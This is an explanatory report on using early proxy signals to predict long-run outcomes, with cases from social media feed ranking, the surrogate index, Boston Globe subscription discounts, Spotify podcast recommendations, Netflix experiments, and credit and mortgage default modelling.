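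The political tweets in the ranked list were angrier than those in the other list by 0.75 standard deviations. Tweets chosen by the ranking were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 standard deviations each), and participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading them (0.17). Participants reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also more happiness.

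Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each reader from the ten tweets they had rated highest out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as before. With only about twenty tweets to choose from, there may have been no polite ones from opponents. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostile tweets became much rarer and the list no longer favoured the reader's own side.

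The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covers one moment in 2023. It can't show whether the ranking changed what people wrote or whom they followed, and such changes would affect the chronological list too. A 2023 experiment with 4,965 X users suggests that the ranking does affect whom people follow. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, as Nature Asia reports. The algorithmic feed increased engagement and made people more likely to follow conservative activists. Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect on whom they followed.

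In a study published in August 2026, Ziv Epstein and colleagues offer an explanation for the gap between behaviour and stated wishes. They collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and compared the values expressed in the posts with those the users said they held, 404 Media (2026) reports. The accounts people followed mostly shared their values, but the ranking was more likely to promote posts that clashed with those values, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. People mostly like posts they agree with, but they often reply to posts they object to, and the ranking gives a reply much more weight than a like. The effect was stronger for Democrats, who objected more to the posts they replied to, the researchers wrote in Fast Company Middle East.

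The rule that actions requiring more effort are better signs of value may not hold for replies. Writing a reply takes more effort than tapping a heart, but people may reply because they are annoyed. Replies could still be a better sign of retention than hearts if arguments bring people back.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged social media news posts into the feed they would like to have. Their feeds resembled one that maximised engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. But people who know that researchers are watching may choose more serious news than they would read at home, so what they say they want is also a proxy.

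The settings people choose don't clearly show what they want either. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that 46% of Americans say they prefer chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones, although the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. Yet research on Twitter in 2022 found that only between 1% and 10% of users had turned the algorithmic feed off. Inertia probably explains much of this. When Meta let people choose to hide like counts on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

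Giving users more of what they say they want, or what researchers think is good for them, does not necessarily reduce engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested several ways of reordering feeds to reduce political hostility, using a browser extension that also recorded how long people spent on each site. Overall, the new rankings reduced time on Facebook and Reddit, as expected if those sites were already maximising it. They increased time on X, although one ranking, which favoured posts with approval from diverse groups, reduced it. X's own ranking was therefore not maximising the time users spent there.

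## Subscriptions and podcasts: predicting the long-run result from early signals

A firm that can't wait for the long-run outcome can try to predict it from what customers do early. For example, a newspaper that wants to know how much a discount will earn over three years can check after six months who is still paying and what they read, and use older records to see how much people who behaved similarly went on to pay. A *surrogate index* combines several early signals into a prediction of the long-run outcome, which analysts then use in place of the actual outcome when they evaluate a new experiment.

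### How the surrogate index works

The method that Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) set out in *The Surrogate Index* needs two sets of data. The past data contain people's early signals *S* and their long-run outcome *Y*. The experiment records who received the new treatment (W = 1), who didn't (W = 0) and everyone's early signals, but it is too recent to include the outcome. Both also contain background facts *X*, such as age. The index is the average outcome in the past data among people with the same signals and background:

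**index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, past data]**

where E stands for the average. Analysts estimate this formula from the past data, apply it to each person in the experiment, and compare the average prediction in the treated and untreated groups.

Suppose that in a newspaper's past data, each extra article a subscriber reads in the first month is associated with $2 more revenue over three years, and still subscribing after six months is associated with $150 more. In an experiment, a newsletter leads subscribers to read three more articles in the first month and raises six-month retention by two percentage points. Its predicted effect is 3 × $2 + 0.02 × $150, or $9 per subscriber. In the earlier advertising example, an index like this could rank Ad B higher within months if the customers it attracted used the service more from the start.

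The predicted effect equals the true average effect if three assumptions hold. In the table, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". S(1) and Y(1) are the signals and outcome a person would have with the treatment, and S(0) and Y(0) are those without it. *P* records which of the two datasets a person belongs to.

| Assumption | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Among people with the same background, chance decides who gets the treatment | W ⊥ (S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1)), given X, in the experiment |
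| The treatment affects the outcome only through the early signals | W ⊥ Y, given S and X, in the experiment |
| The same signals go with the same outcomes in the old and new data | P ⊥ Y, given S and X |

Random assignment guarantees the first of these. Analysts can't test the other two when they need the index, because they don't yet know the long-run outcome for anyone in the experiment.

There are good reasons to doubt both assumptions. A permanent change, such as a new way of ranking posts, continues to affect people after the early signals are measured, so Sigerson and colleagues note that it violates the second assumption by definition. Hidden factors can also make a signal look more valuable than it is. If free time accounts for half of the $2 associated with each article read, persuading someone to read one more will bring in only $1. A treatment can also change the relation between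 the signal and the long-term outcome by changing who sends the signal. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, give the example of a newspaper section that only very loyal subscribers normally read. If a promotion sends less loyal subscribers there, the index will wrongly score them as loyal.

### When the prediction has the wrong sign

An index can predict a gain from a treatment that does harm. Suppose that *S* is the number of times a user visits each week, *W* is a stream of daily notifications, and later revenue is

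**Y = 2S − 3W**

Nobody in the past data received the notifications, so *W* was always zero and analysts correctly learned that each visit goes with 2 more in revenue. In the new experiment, the notifications raise visits from one a week to two:

| | Visits | Predicted revenue | True revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notifications | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Notifications | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Effect | +1 | +2 | −1 |

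Researchers call this the *surrogate paradox*. The treatment raises a signal that is associated with a better outcome, yet it makes the outcome worse. The notifications annoy people, which lowers the outcome by 3 but doesn't show up in visits. More past data would not help, since the estimate of 2 per visit is already right.

Adding signals can help if they capture an effect that the existing signals miss. Athey and colleagues give the example of a firm that learns from informative ads that clicks are correlated with purchases, then uses that relationship to predict purchases from a clickbait ad. Clicks alone will make the ad look good. Adding time spent on the advertiser's site to the index should make the prediction more accurate, because people who feel tricked leave quickly.

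Athey and colleagues prove that without the second assumption, no amount of data can rule out any size of effect if the outcome could be any number. The firm can get a useful range only by assuming a limit on the direct effect. If it assumes that a treatment's direct effect is at most $5 either way, and that the old and new data are comparable, it can conclude that the true effect is within $5 of the prediction.

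### A test with nine years of results

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California, for which they had 36 quarters of results. A randomised trial with 5,445 participants in Riverside had found that the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The researchers hid Riverside's long-run results and tried to predict them from the early ones. Their past data came from 13,725 people at three other sites.

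They compared the index with the simple assumption that the average effect so far would last:

| Quarters of results used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the true figure, while the simple method gave almost twice the true effect because the early gains later faded. The index was also more precise than the nine-year measurement itself, with a standard error 35% smaller. (The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance.)

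However, the researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they also had data for the other 30. With only one quarter, the index gave about a sixth of the true effect, and they could not have detected the error from that quarter's data. The past data were also unusually suitable because they came from the same programme at other sites, although Riverside put more emphasis on getting people into any job quickly. Athey and colleagues propose a library of indices that have already matched long-run results for a given type of programme, but it would have no index for a firm with a new kind of product.

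### Discounts at *The Boston Globe*

Yang and colleagues used a surrogate index to decide which digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. A discount can persuade someone to stay, but it wastes money on people who would have stayed anyway. The newspaper wanted to maximise revenue over three years without waiting that long to find out how.

In August 2018, the researchers ran an experiment with about 45,000 subscribers. They gave 806 of them an eight-week discount, from $6.93 to $4.99 a week. Subscribers with a high predicted risk of cancelling had a higher chance of getting the discount, but everyone had some chance. The early signals were the revenue from each subscriber over the next six months and the number of articles they read in each of the site's 20 most visited sections. The researchers used records from 2015 to 2018 to predict three-year revenue from these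 signals, then trained a model to choose who should get the discount.

Short-term revenue is a poor guide here because a discount costs money immediately and pays off later. For each person who would have paid full price for those eight weeks, the newspaper gives up $15.52. Suppose some of them would have cancelled when the eight weeks ended, but the discount persuades them to stay for good. After six months, each has paid for 18 extra weeks, or about $125, so the discount pays for itself if it retains one recipient in eight. After 18 months, each has paid about $485, and retaining one in 31 is enough. A discount that retains one in 20 would therefore still be losing money after six months but would have more than paid for itself after 18.

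The model assigned the discount to 21% of subscribers. The predicted gain over three years, compared with giving it to nobody, was $40 per subscriber (95% confidence interval $10 to $75), or $1.7 million in total. Along with the people most likely to cancel, the model tended to target newer subscribers, people who read a moderate number of sports articles, and some who seemed very unlikely to leave.

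The second experiment, in July 2019, covered about 95,000 subscribers and tested six offers: a thank-you email, a $20 gift card and four discounts. The researchers used the first experiment's results to choose the 5,688 people who received an offer, but added some randomness so that they could keep learning. The two smallest discounts, both to $5.99 a week, reduced cancellations the most. Under the resulting plan, 23% of subscribers would receive nothing, 25% would receive only a thank-you email, and 52% would receive one of the two small discounts. The predicted gain was $30 per subscriber ($12 to $50), or $2.8 million in total.

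Yang and colleagues used the index to forecast that the two plans would bring a total benefit of $4–5 million over three years. They checked the method against actual revenue from the first experiment once 18 months had passed.

For this check, the researchers used the index to predict 18-month revenue and compared the discounts chosen this way with those chosen by models trained on other outcomes. Choosing discounts based on revenue from the first one to six months was not detectably better than giving none. Choosing them based on the index was significantly better, provided the index used at least two months of signals. One month of signals covered how people behaved during the discount but not how they reacted when the price went back up.

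The researchers also trained a model on the true 18-month revenue, which a firm would normally not have in time. The model trained on the index did $8 per subscriber worse, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 worse to $5 better. The difference could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to show that the two models were equally good. They made the same choice for 72% of subscribers, so the comparison depended on the remaining 28%, few of whom had received the discount. A loss of $24 would be substantial next to the predicted gain of $40, although the two figures cover different periods.

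The index suited this case for two reasons. First, the discount lasted only eight weeks, so most of its effect had time to appear in six months of signals, which would not be true of a permanent change. Second, the newspaper only needed to decide who should get a discount. Yang and colleagues show that this requires predicting the correct sign of the effect for each kind of subscriber, but not its size. If the index predicts a gain of $40 from giving someone the discount and the true gain is $5, the decision is still correct.

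Conditions may also change between experiments. Only one discount, to $4.99 for eight weeks, was tested in both 2018 and 2019. Its effects differed somewhat between the two years, so the researchers used only the 2019 data for their final plan.

### Why early signals can beat the real outcome

Early signals can be a better training target than true long-run revenue, even when a firm has the revenue data. Huang and Ascarza (2024) argue in *Doing More with Less* that early signals are especially useful for targeting when the outcome is a sum of many repeated actions, such as purchases. Over time, each customer's total picks up more variation unrelated to the treatment.

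For example, suppose a coupon adds $5 to each customer's spending, all of it in the first three months, and that monthly spending typically varies by $20 for unrelated reasons. This variation comes to about $35 over three months and $120 over three years. A firm would need 12 times as many customers to measure the $5 as precisely from three-year totals as from three-month totals. Targeting makes the problem worse, because the firm has to estimate the effect separately for many kinds of customer.

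An index leaves out the variation in long-run results that early signals can't explain. Site visits worked better than purchases as a training label in the display advertising study for the same reason. True revenue includes that variation, so the *Globe* model trained on it was an imperfect standard, since it had to learn from the same 806 discounts.

### Podcasts on Spotify

Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that listeners will return to for months, but for a new show, nobody knows yet whether they will. In *Impatient Bandits* (2025), Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues measure success by the number of days on which someone listens to a show during the 60 days after discovering it. If Spotify waits for that number, it has to recommend new shows for two months without knowing how well they do, but if it uses a quick proxy, such as whether the listener returns the next day, it may promote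 the wrong ones.

Their method updates its estimate of each show every day. It starts from past shows, which provide the typical number of listening days, how much shows differ, and how strongly early listening goes with later listening. In this invented example, the average show gets 3 listening days out of 60, and shows typically differ from that by 1. In the first week, the average show gets 1.5 days, and shows typically differ by 0.25. The correlation between the two measures is 0.8. Individual listeners differ from their show's first-week average by about 1 day. If *n* people have tried a new show, the estimate of its 60-day figure is

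**3 + [0.2 / (0.0625 + 1/n)] × (first-week average − 1.5)**

where 0.2 is the covariance between the two measures across shows (0.8 × 1 × 0.25), 0.0625 is the variance of the first-week figure across shows (0.25²), and 1/n is the noise from having only *n* listeners. Suppose the new show's listeners average 2 days in the first week:

| Listeners so far | Estimated listening days out of 60 | Typical error |
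|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 3.8 | 0.82 |
| 160 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited | 4.6 | 0.60 |

When a show has few listeners, its estimate stays close to that of an ordinary show. More listeners make the estimate more reliable, but even a perfect measurement of the first week leaves the later weeks uncertain, and that uncertainty shrinks only as more days pass. Spotify's version does the same calculation with all 60 days at once and can account for each listener's tastes.

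### Exploring new shows

Spotify learns about a show only by recommending it. If it always picks the show with the highest estimate, it may never find out that a show with an unlucky start is excellent. Algorithms that learn from the results of their own choices are called bandits, after "one-armed bandits", a nickname for slot machines.

The paper's algorithm uses *Thompson sampling*. For each recommendation, it draws a random value for every show from the range that the current data make plausible, and recommends the show with the highest draw. Suppose an established show is known to get 4.5 listening days, and the new show has an estimate of 3.8 with a typical error of 0.82. The new show will have the higher draw about 20% of the time. If more data leave the estimate at 3.8 but halve the error, this falls to about 4%. The algorithm therefore keeps trying shows that might still turn out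 to be the best and recommends the others less and less often.

Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the average listening the algorithm loses by not always recommending the best show. Early data lower that limit in proportion to the uncertainty they remove. In the example, perfect first-week data reduce the typical error from 1 to 0.6, so the limit would fall by 40%.

They tested the algorithm in simulations based on real listening records from 2021 and 2022. With 200 shows to choose from, it did almost as well as an imaginary version that received all 60 days of results immediately. An algorithm that waited for complete results did badly for the first 60 days, then improved. One that maximised next-day returns kept falling further behind. In a more realistic simulation, a new show replaced an old one every day, and each show was available for only 60 days. Under those conditions,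 waiting for complete results was no better than maximising next-day returns, and the new algorithm lost less than half as much listening as either.

The method depends heavily on what it has learned from past shows. When the researchers replaced this knowledge with uninformative starting values, the algorithm did about as badly as the one that waited. It would therefore struggle with an unfamiliar kind of show if early listening were related to later listening in a different way. The index's third assumption can fail in the same way, but here later data gradually correct the mistake.

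### Spotify's live test

Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test of the estimates in a system with hundreds of millions of users. Both versions ranked podcasts that the user had never played, with the formula

**score = Pr(user tries the show | sees it) × expected listening days after trying it**

The control version estimated listening days only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, and gave newer shows a standard value. The new version also learned from incomplete listening records. It did not use Thompson sampling or any other deliberate exploration, so the live test measures only the benefit of the better estimates.

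| Change compared with the control version | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations seen | +2% | almost none |
| Shows tried, per recommendation | almost +30% | slightly lower |
| Listening days over 60 days, per recommendation | over +50% | +7% |
| Listening minutes over 60 days, per recommendation | over +50% | over +10% |

The gain for new shows came partly from more people trying them and partly from people staying longer. Each trial led to at least 15% more listening days (1.5 divided by 1.3). Across all shows, slightly fewer people tried a recommended podcast, but they listened more over the next two months. A team that judged the change by the number of shows people tried would have rejected it.

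The results are stronger evidence than a forecast because Zhang and colleagues measured actual listening over 60 days. But they counted only the time people spent on a recommended podcast after starting it from the recommendation. Some of that listening may have replaced time spent on other podcasts, and the test doesn't show whether people kept paying for Spotify. Three of the five researchers did the work at Spotify, which later used the method for podcast recommendations to all its users.

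### Proxies learned from past experiments

The *Globe* and Spotify methods learn from ordinary records, in which keen customers tend to do more of everything. Firms that run many experiments can instead check whether changes that raised a signal in the first week also raised retention months later. If they did, the signal is probably a good proxy for similar changes. Sigerson and colleagues' workshop generally preferred this approach. Zito and colleagues' combined proxies, described earlier, are an example.

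Netflix used a similar method to build a new proxy for tests of features meant to increase engagement, such as better recommendations. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company checked it on 123 past tests. The researchers estimated how much Netflix's main long-term metric would have gained in total if the company had used the new proxy to decide what to launch, and compared this with the gain from using the old proxy. The new proxy did better, so Netflix adopted it and has since computed it for 257 tests.

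Learning such a proxy by plotting each experiment's long-run effect against its short-run effect and fitting a line can be badly misleading, because both effects are measured on the same people. If one group happens to contain more keen users, it will have more visits in the first week and more revenue later, even if the change being tested did nothing. Across many experiments, these chance differences make it look as if raising visits raises revenue.

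The size of the error depends on how much of the variation in measured effects is due to chance. In a simple model,

**fitted slope = (true slope × real variation + user slope × chance variation) / (real variation + chance variation)**

The true slope is how much later revenue changes when a new feature adds one visit. The user slope is how much more revenue goes with each extra visit among ordinary users. Suppose the true slope is −1, because the features work by nagging people, and the user slope is 2. If the real effects on visits have a variance of 1 and chance adds a variance of 3, the fitted slope is (−1 + 6)/4, or 1.25, and the firm would wrongly conclude that nagging people increases later revenue.

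As a quick check, Sigerson and colleagues suggest shuffling the labels so that each "experiment" compares two random groups. This removes the real effects, so any slope comes from chance. In the example, the slope would be 2.

They also list several remedies, which would have these results in the example:

| Method | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| Fit a line to all the experiments | 1.25 |
| Use ten times as many people in each experiment | −0.31 |
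| Split each experiment in half, and take the short-run effect from one half and the long-run effect from the other | −0.14 |
| Estimate the chance variation and subtract it | −1 |

Bigger experiments reduce the noise, but companies have a limited number of users. Splitting each experiment removes the false link because the two measurements come from different people, but noise still pulls the slope towards zero. Subtracting the chance variation works exactly here because the firm in the example knows how large it is. In practice, the firm has to estimate it from differences between users. Netflix has developed corrections of this kind.

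Noise also affects which proxy is best. A small experiment may need a sensitive proxy even if it is only loosely related to the long-run goal, while a larger one can use a less sensitive proxy that follows the goal more closely. If a firm learns one formula from all its experiments and uses it everywhere, its proxy won't adjust to the size of each experiment.

### Two weeks and two months at Netflix

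The best available proxy is often an early measurement of the target. The 95% agreement in 200 Netflix tests, mentioned earlier, comes from *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses the first 14 days of a metric to predict the effect on the same metric on day 63, then compares the statistical conclusions from these predictions with those from the actual day-63 results for 1,098 test groups.

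The prediction is less reliable for changes that work than the 95% figure suggests. Of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the day-63 results, it identified 79% in one analysis and 65% in another. The overall figure can still be high because most changes have no detectable effect, and those are easy to classify correctly. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 changes deserve a launch. A rule that never launches anything would be right 90% of the time. A rule that is right 95% of the time could still miss 21 of the 100 good changes and wrongly approve 29 of the other 900.

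The 95% therefore suggests that two-week tests usually lead to the same decision, but a company that relies on them may miss a fair number of real improvements. Some apparent misses may also be errors in the day-63 measurement, which is also noisy.

### When to use something more complicated

Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop agreed that this early version of the target is often hard to beat. They mostly judged a proxy by whether it led to the right decision, which is easier than predicting the size of an effect. They were sceptical of elaborate indices, partly because managers lose trust when nobody can explain why a predicted effect went up or down.

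A more elaborate index is most useful when the early version is missing or misleading. A two-week test can't measure how many people use a service at least once a month, and bookings may be too rare to count. Early revenue can be a bad guide to later revenue if a change raises revenue at first but drives people away. In the *Globe* case, it was misleading for the opposite reason. Participants also singled out new products and radical redesigns, although past data are least likely to apply to them.

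Even a good index works only for the kind of change it was learned from. An index based on notification tests could be very misleading for a change in ranking, and it may become outdated as the notifications change. It can also fail once teams try to raise its signals directly, as in the workshop's example of a notification sent every seven days to raise day-7 engagement. These failures are easy to overlook because an index tends to give narrow confidence intervals, which account for chance errors in the data but not for wrong assumptions. In the notification example above, a very large experiment would have given a precise estimate of +2 when the true effect was −1.

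Only long experiments can reveal such errors. To learn an index from experiments alone, a firm needs at least as many long experiments as signals, and few firms have that many. But workshop participants thought that even one or a few were very valuable for checking an existing index. Yang and colleagues could check theirs because the *Globe* tracked both groups' payments for 18 months, long after it had begun using the index to choose who received the next offers.

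## Consumer loans: early missed payments and the result of the whole loan

A lender wants to know whether a loan will make money, but finding out can take years. *The Boston Globe* could check its predictions of subscriber value after 18 months, while a mortgage may default in its seventh year. Lenders therefore train their models on a simpler outcome, how late the borrower's payments were during an early part of the loan.

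### How a loan becomes "good" or "bad"

To label a past loan, a lender chooses a threshold of days overdue and an *outcome window*, the period in which late payments count. The loan is "bad" if the borrower falls that far behind within the window, and "good" otherwise. A model called a scorecard then uses what the lender knows when a borrower applies to predict the chance that a new loan will turn out bad.

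Suppose a lender makes four $10,000 loans at 15% a year, each due in 36 monthly payments of about $347. A loan counts as bad if the borrower falls 90 days behind, and the lender recovers nothing after a borrower stops paying.

| Borrower | Money received minus money lent | Label with a 24-month window | Label with a 36-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes all 36 payments | +$2,480 | Good | Good |
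| Repays everything in month 3 | +$367 | Good | Good |
| Stops paying in month 30 | +$53 | Good | Bad |
| Stops paying in month 10 | −$6,880 | Bad | Bad |

The default in month 30 falls outside the 24-month window. A 36-month window includes it, but the lender has to wait another year for its labels. Under either window, the borrower who repaid in month 3 gets the same label as the one who paid interest for three years. The lender can lend the early repayment to someone else, but first has to find and check another borrower. The longer window also gives the loan that brought in $53 the same label as the one that lost $6,880.

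### Early instalments and a 12-month label

Many lenders look at much less than 24 months. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *DeRisk* that financial institutions typically judge their models on the first few instalments, because they give priority to short-term results and because early labels are convenient for debt collection. The researchers, some of whom worked at the Chinese lender Fintopia, also judged their own models mainly on how well the models could identify borrowers whose first instalment would be more than 30 days overdue.

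However, the models were trained to predict a different label, whether a borrower had been at least 15 days overdue on any payment in 12 months. The dataset contained credit reports and repayment records for 582,996 borrowers. The training data ran from August 2020 to May 2021, and the test data came from the next two months. One model used the borrower's general profile, and another used the history of their loans, credit cards and credit checks. The table gives each model's AUC.

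| Training label | Profile model | History model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days overdue on any payment in 12 months | 0.6499 | 0.6156 |
| 15 days overdue on the first instalment | 0.6392 | 0.6113 |
| 30 days overdue on the first instalment | 0.6363 | 0.6105 |

The models trained on the same outcome used in the test did worst. One likely reason is that the 12-month label marked about one borrower in 11 as bad, while the 30-day label marked one in 51, so the training data contained roughly 39,000 bad cases with the 12-month label and 8,400 with the 30-day label. A missed first instalment is rarer than a late payment at some point in a year, whereas in display advertising the early signal was the more common one. Liang and colleagues add that the 12-month label was more stable, while the share of bad first instalments changed with the economy and with the lender's screening of applicants.

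They estimate that raising AUC by 0.01 reduces bad debts by about 5%. Changing the label raised the profile model's AUC by 0.0136, slightly more than their finished system's 0.0128 gain over the type of model the company had been using.

The study doesn't show that the 12-month label predicts the result of a whole loan, because every test used one of the first three instalments. It also doesn't seem to account for the delay before labels are available. If the 12 months begin when the loan does, a loan made in May 2021 wouldn't have had a label until May 2022, too late to train a model for people applying in June 2021.

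### Young loans that look safe

A lender that doesn't want to wait can include young loans in its training data and count them as good until they fail. These labels are provisional, like those of recent ad clicks, but they can stay wrong for years instead of weeks.

Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026), in *Drift or Immaturity?*, measured the effect with 4.2 million American mortgages, 200,000 from each year between 1999 and 2019. A mortgage counted as a default if, within seven years, it became at least 180 days overdue or ended in foreclosure or a similar loss. For each year from 2006 to 2018, the researchers trained models only on outcomes dated up to the end of that year, then compared the models' predictions for the six youngest yearly cohorts with what happened later.

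The models with provisional labels underestimated default rates by a median of 66% in 2006–2012 and 59% in 2013–2018. A model that underestimates the rate by 66% would predict a default rate of about 1.4% for a cohort in which 4% of borrowers eventually default.

The remedy is to divide by the cohort's *maturity*, the share of its eventual defaults that have already happened. A lender can estimate this from older cohorts. Suppose they show that 7.5% of all defaults within seven years happen in the first year and 25% in the first two years:

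| Age of cohort (10,000 loans each) | Defaults so far | Rate so far | Maturity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 400 | 4% | 100% | 4% |
| 2 years | 150 | 1.5% | 25% | 6% |
| 1 year | 30 | 0.3% | 7.5% | 4% |

After the correction, the two-year-old cohort is the riskiest and the newest loans are no safer than the oldest, although the rates so far make lending look steadily safer. The correction also magnifies chance variation. A count of 30 defaults typically varies by five or six, which moves the corrected rate by about 0.7 percentage points.

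To train a model on individual loans, Yin and colleagues treat a loan that hasn't defaulted as undecided instead of good. They use its cohort's maturity as the probability that a default would have appeared by now. They also test Chapelle's delay model for ad clicks, which handles undecided cases in a similar way.

| Training labels | Median error, 2006–2012 | Median error, 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|
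| True seven-year outcomes (not available at the time) | 3% | 3% |
| Provisional labels | 66% | 59% |
| Only loans old enough to have complete outcomes | 78% | 116% |
| Provisional labels corrected for maturity | 49% | 26% |
| Chapelle's delay model | 38% | 23% |

Waiting for complete outcomes was worse than using the provisional labels. Default rates changed tenfold in the housing crisis, so models trained only on old loans predicted far too few defaults when the crisis came and usually too many after it. The correction reduced the error by more than half after 2012, but by much less during the crisis, because falling house prices affected loans of every age at once and made the timing of earlier defaults a poor guide.

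Correcting for maturity hardly changes how a model ranks loans made in the same year, because it raises all their predicted risks together. A lender that simply approves the safest half of this year's applicants would gain almost nothing from it. The correction matters more to a lender that uses the predicted probability to set interest rates or decide how much money to hold against losses. In the crisis, borrowers with high credit scores tended to default later than others, so provisional labels understated their risk the most. Correcting with a single maturity figure for each cohort leaves that error in the ranking.

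### Mistaking youth for a change in risk

Many companies monitor their models with drift detectors, programs that compare recent data with older data and raise an alarm if the two differ. With provisional labels, the youngest loans have the fewest defaults, so a detector can report a fall in risk that has not happened.

More data makes the mistake more likely. In the example above, 1,000 loans per cohort would produce about 3 defaults after one year and, at the same risk, 10 after two, a difference that could be due to chance. With 100,000 loans per cohort, the counts would be 300 and 1,000, and the detector would correctly detect a difference between the cohorts, although they differ only in age. Some training methods then discard the older data as out of date, which leaves only the loans with the least complete labels. When Yin and colleagues increased the sample from 10,000 to 200,000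 mortgages a year, the error of one such method rose from 79% to 90%. When they weighted cohorts by maturity, the same increase reduced the error from 64% to 50%.

The correction is less clearly useful for detecting changes in the default rate. With provisional labels, ADWIN, a common change detector, missed no genuine changes but raised 15 false alarms that the mortgage default rate had fallen. Corrected labels reduced the false alarms to between 2 and 4, depending on how the researchers estimated maturity, but the detector then missed between 6 and 16 genuine changes.

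Dividing by maturity can reverse the direction of a change if newer loans default at a different pace from older ones. Yin and colleagues describe a two-year-old cohort that goes through its defaults 30% faster than earlier cohorts but will have a 10% lower default rate after seven years. The correction makes its seven-year rate look 7% higher than theirs. The lender could try to estimate the new cohort's pace from its early defaults. But in a similar example, the lender would need 58 times as much data to predict the seven-year rate as precisely as it could if it already knew the pace.

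The mortgage results were exploratory, because the researchers changed parts of the analysis after seeing the data. They then registered a detailed plan for a replication before downloading its data. The replication used 1.37 million American small-business loans and 3.9 million federal civil court cases, where the task was to predict settlement. Correcting for maturity reduced the error in the predicted rates by 73% for the loans and 91% for the court cases. Yin and colleagues point out that this is a low bar, because the comparison was with no correction. With the correction, ADWIN raised 3 false alarms on the small-business loans instead of 100, but missed 8 real changes instead of none.

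### Applicants the lender turned down

A lender that waits will eventually have complete labels for its young loans, but it still won't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, because its data contain outcomes only for people it lent to.

A model trained only on approved loans can learn misleading patterns. Suppose a lender accepts self-employed people only if they have large savings, and the model doesn't use data on savings. The self-employed borrowers it accepts will repay unusually well, so the model will learn that self-employment is a good sign. If the lender then relies on the model alone, it will approve self-employed people who have no savings. Social media platforms have the same problem when they study the relation between quality and engagement using only the posts they chose to show.

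*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses rare data that includes loans to applicants the lender would normally have rejected. Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applicants at random. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning that the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans that Monedo had approved in the normal way.

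Most lenders approve no applicants at random, so they try *reject inference*, guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved and adding the guesses to the training data. The simplest method counts every rejected applicant as bad. *Parcelling* sorts rejected applicants into bands by predicted risk and randomly labels a plausible share of each band as bad. *Reweighting* gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the people the lender usually rejects, without guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved.

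Kozodoi and colleagues propose a more cautious method, bias-aware self-learning. It first sets aside the rejected applicants least like the accepted ones, since guesses about them would be unreliable, and those most like the accepted ones, since they would add little. A simple model then labels only the remaining applicants for whom its predictions are most certain. The method adds more bad cases than good ones to the training data because rejected applicants are riskier. A stronger model trains on the enlarged data, and the process repeats until the results stop improving.

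The researchers tested each method on the random approvals. The last column shows the share of bad loans if the lender approved the safest 20–40% of applicants, Monedo's usual range.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Count them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
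| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Even the best method reduced the share of bad loans by less than two percentage points. That isn't surprising, because the guesses come from a model trained only on data from accepted borrowers. They apply patterns from that data to new cases, but they can't add information that nobody recorded.

The rejected applicants mattered more for judging a model than for training it. In an earlier paper, *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues trained models with different settings and compared their AUCs on accepted applicants with their AUCs on a sample of both accepted and rejected applicants. The rank correlation was 0.01, so choosing the model that did best on accepted applicants was hardly better than choosing at random. The correlation might have been higher if they had compared very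 different kinds of models instead of variants of one.

A lender without random approvals can use rejected applicants' predicted risk to include them in the test. Suppose a new model would approve 100 past applicants. The lender had accepted 60 of them, and 6 of those loans went bad. It had rejected the other 40, whose average predicted risk on its old scorecard was 50%. Based on the 60 alone, the lender would expect 10% of the new model's loans to go bad. Adding the 20 expected failures among the other 40 raises the estimate to 26%.

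The method in the 2024 paper applies the same idea by drawing random outcomes for the rejected applicants according to their predicted risks, scoring the model, and averaging the result over many draws. Compared with testing on accepted applicants alone, it cut the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 to 0.011, and in the estimated share of bad loans from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points.

Kozodoi and colleagues also estimated how much profit the improvements would add if a lender loses half of what a defaulting borrower owes. On an average loan of $375, better training added $2.97. Better evaluation added $29.27, because it helped the lender choose what share of applicants to approve. The loan terms used in these estimates came from statistics on the American market, not from Monedo's accounts.

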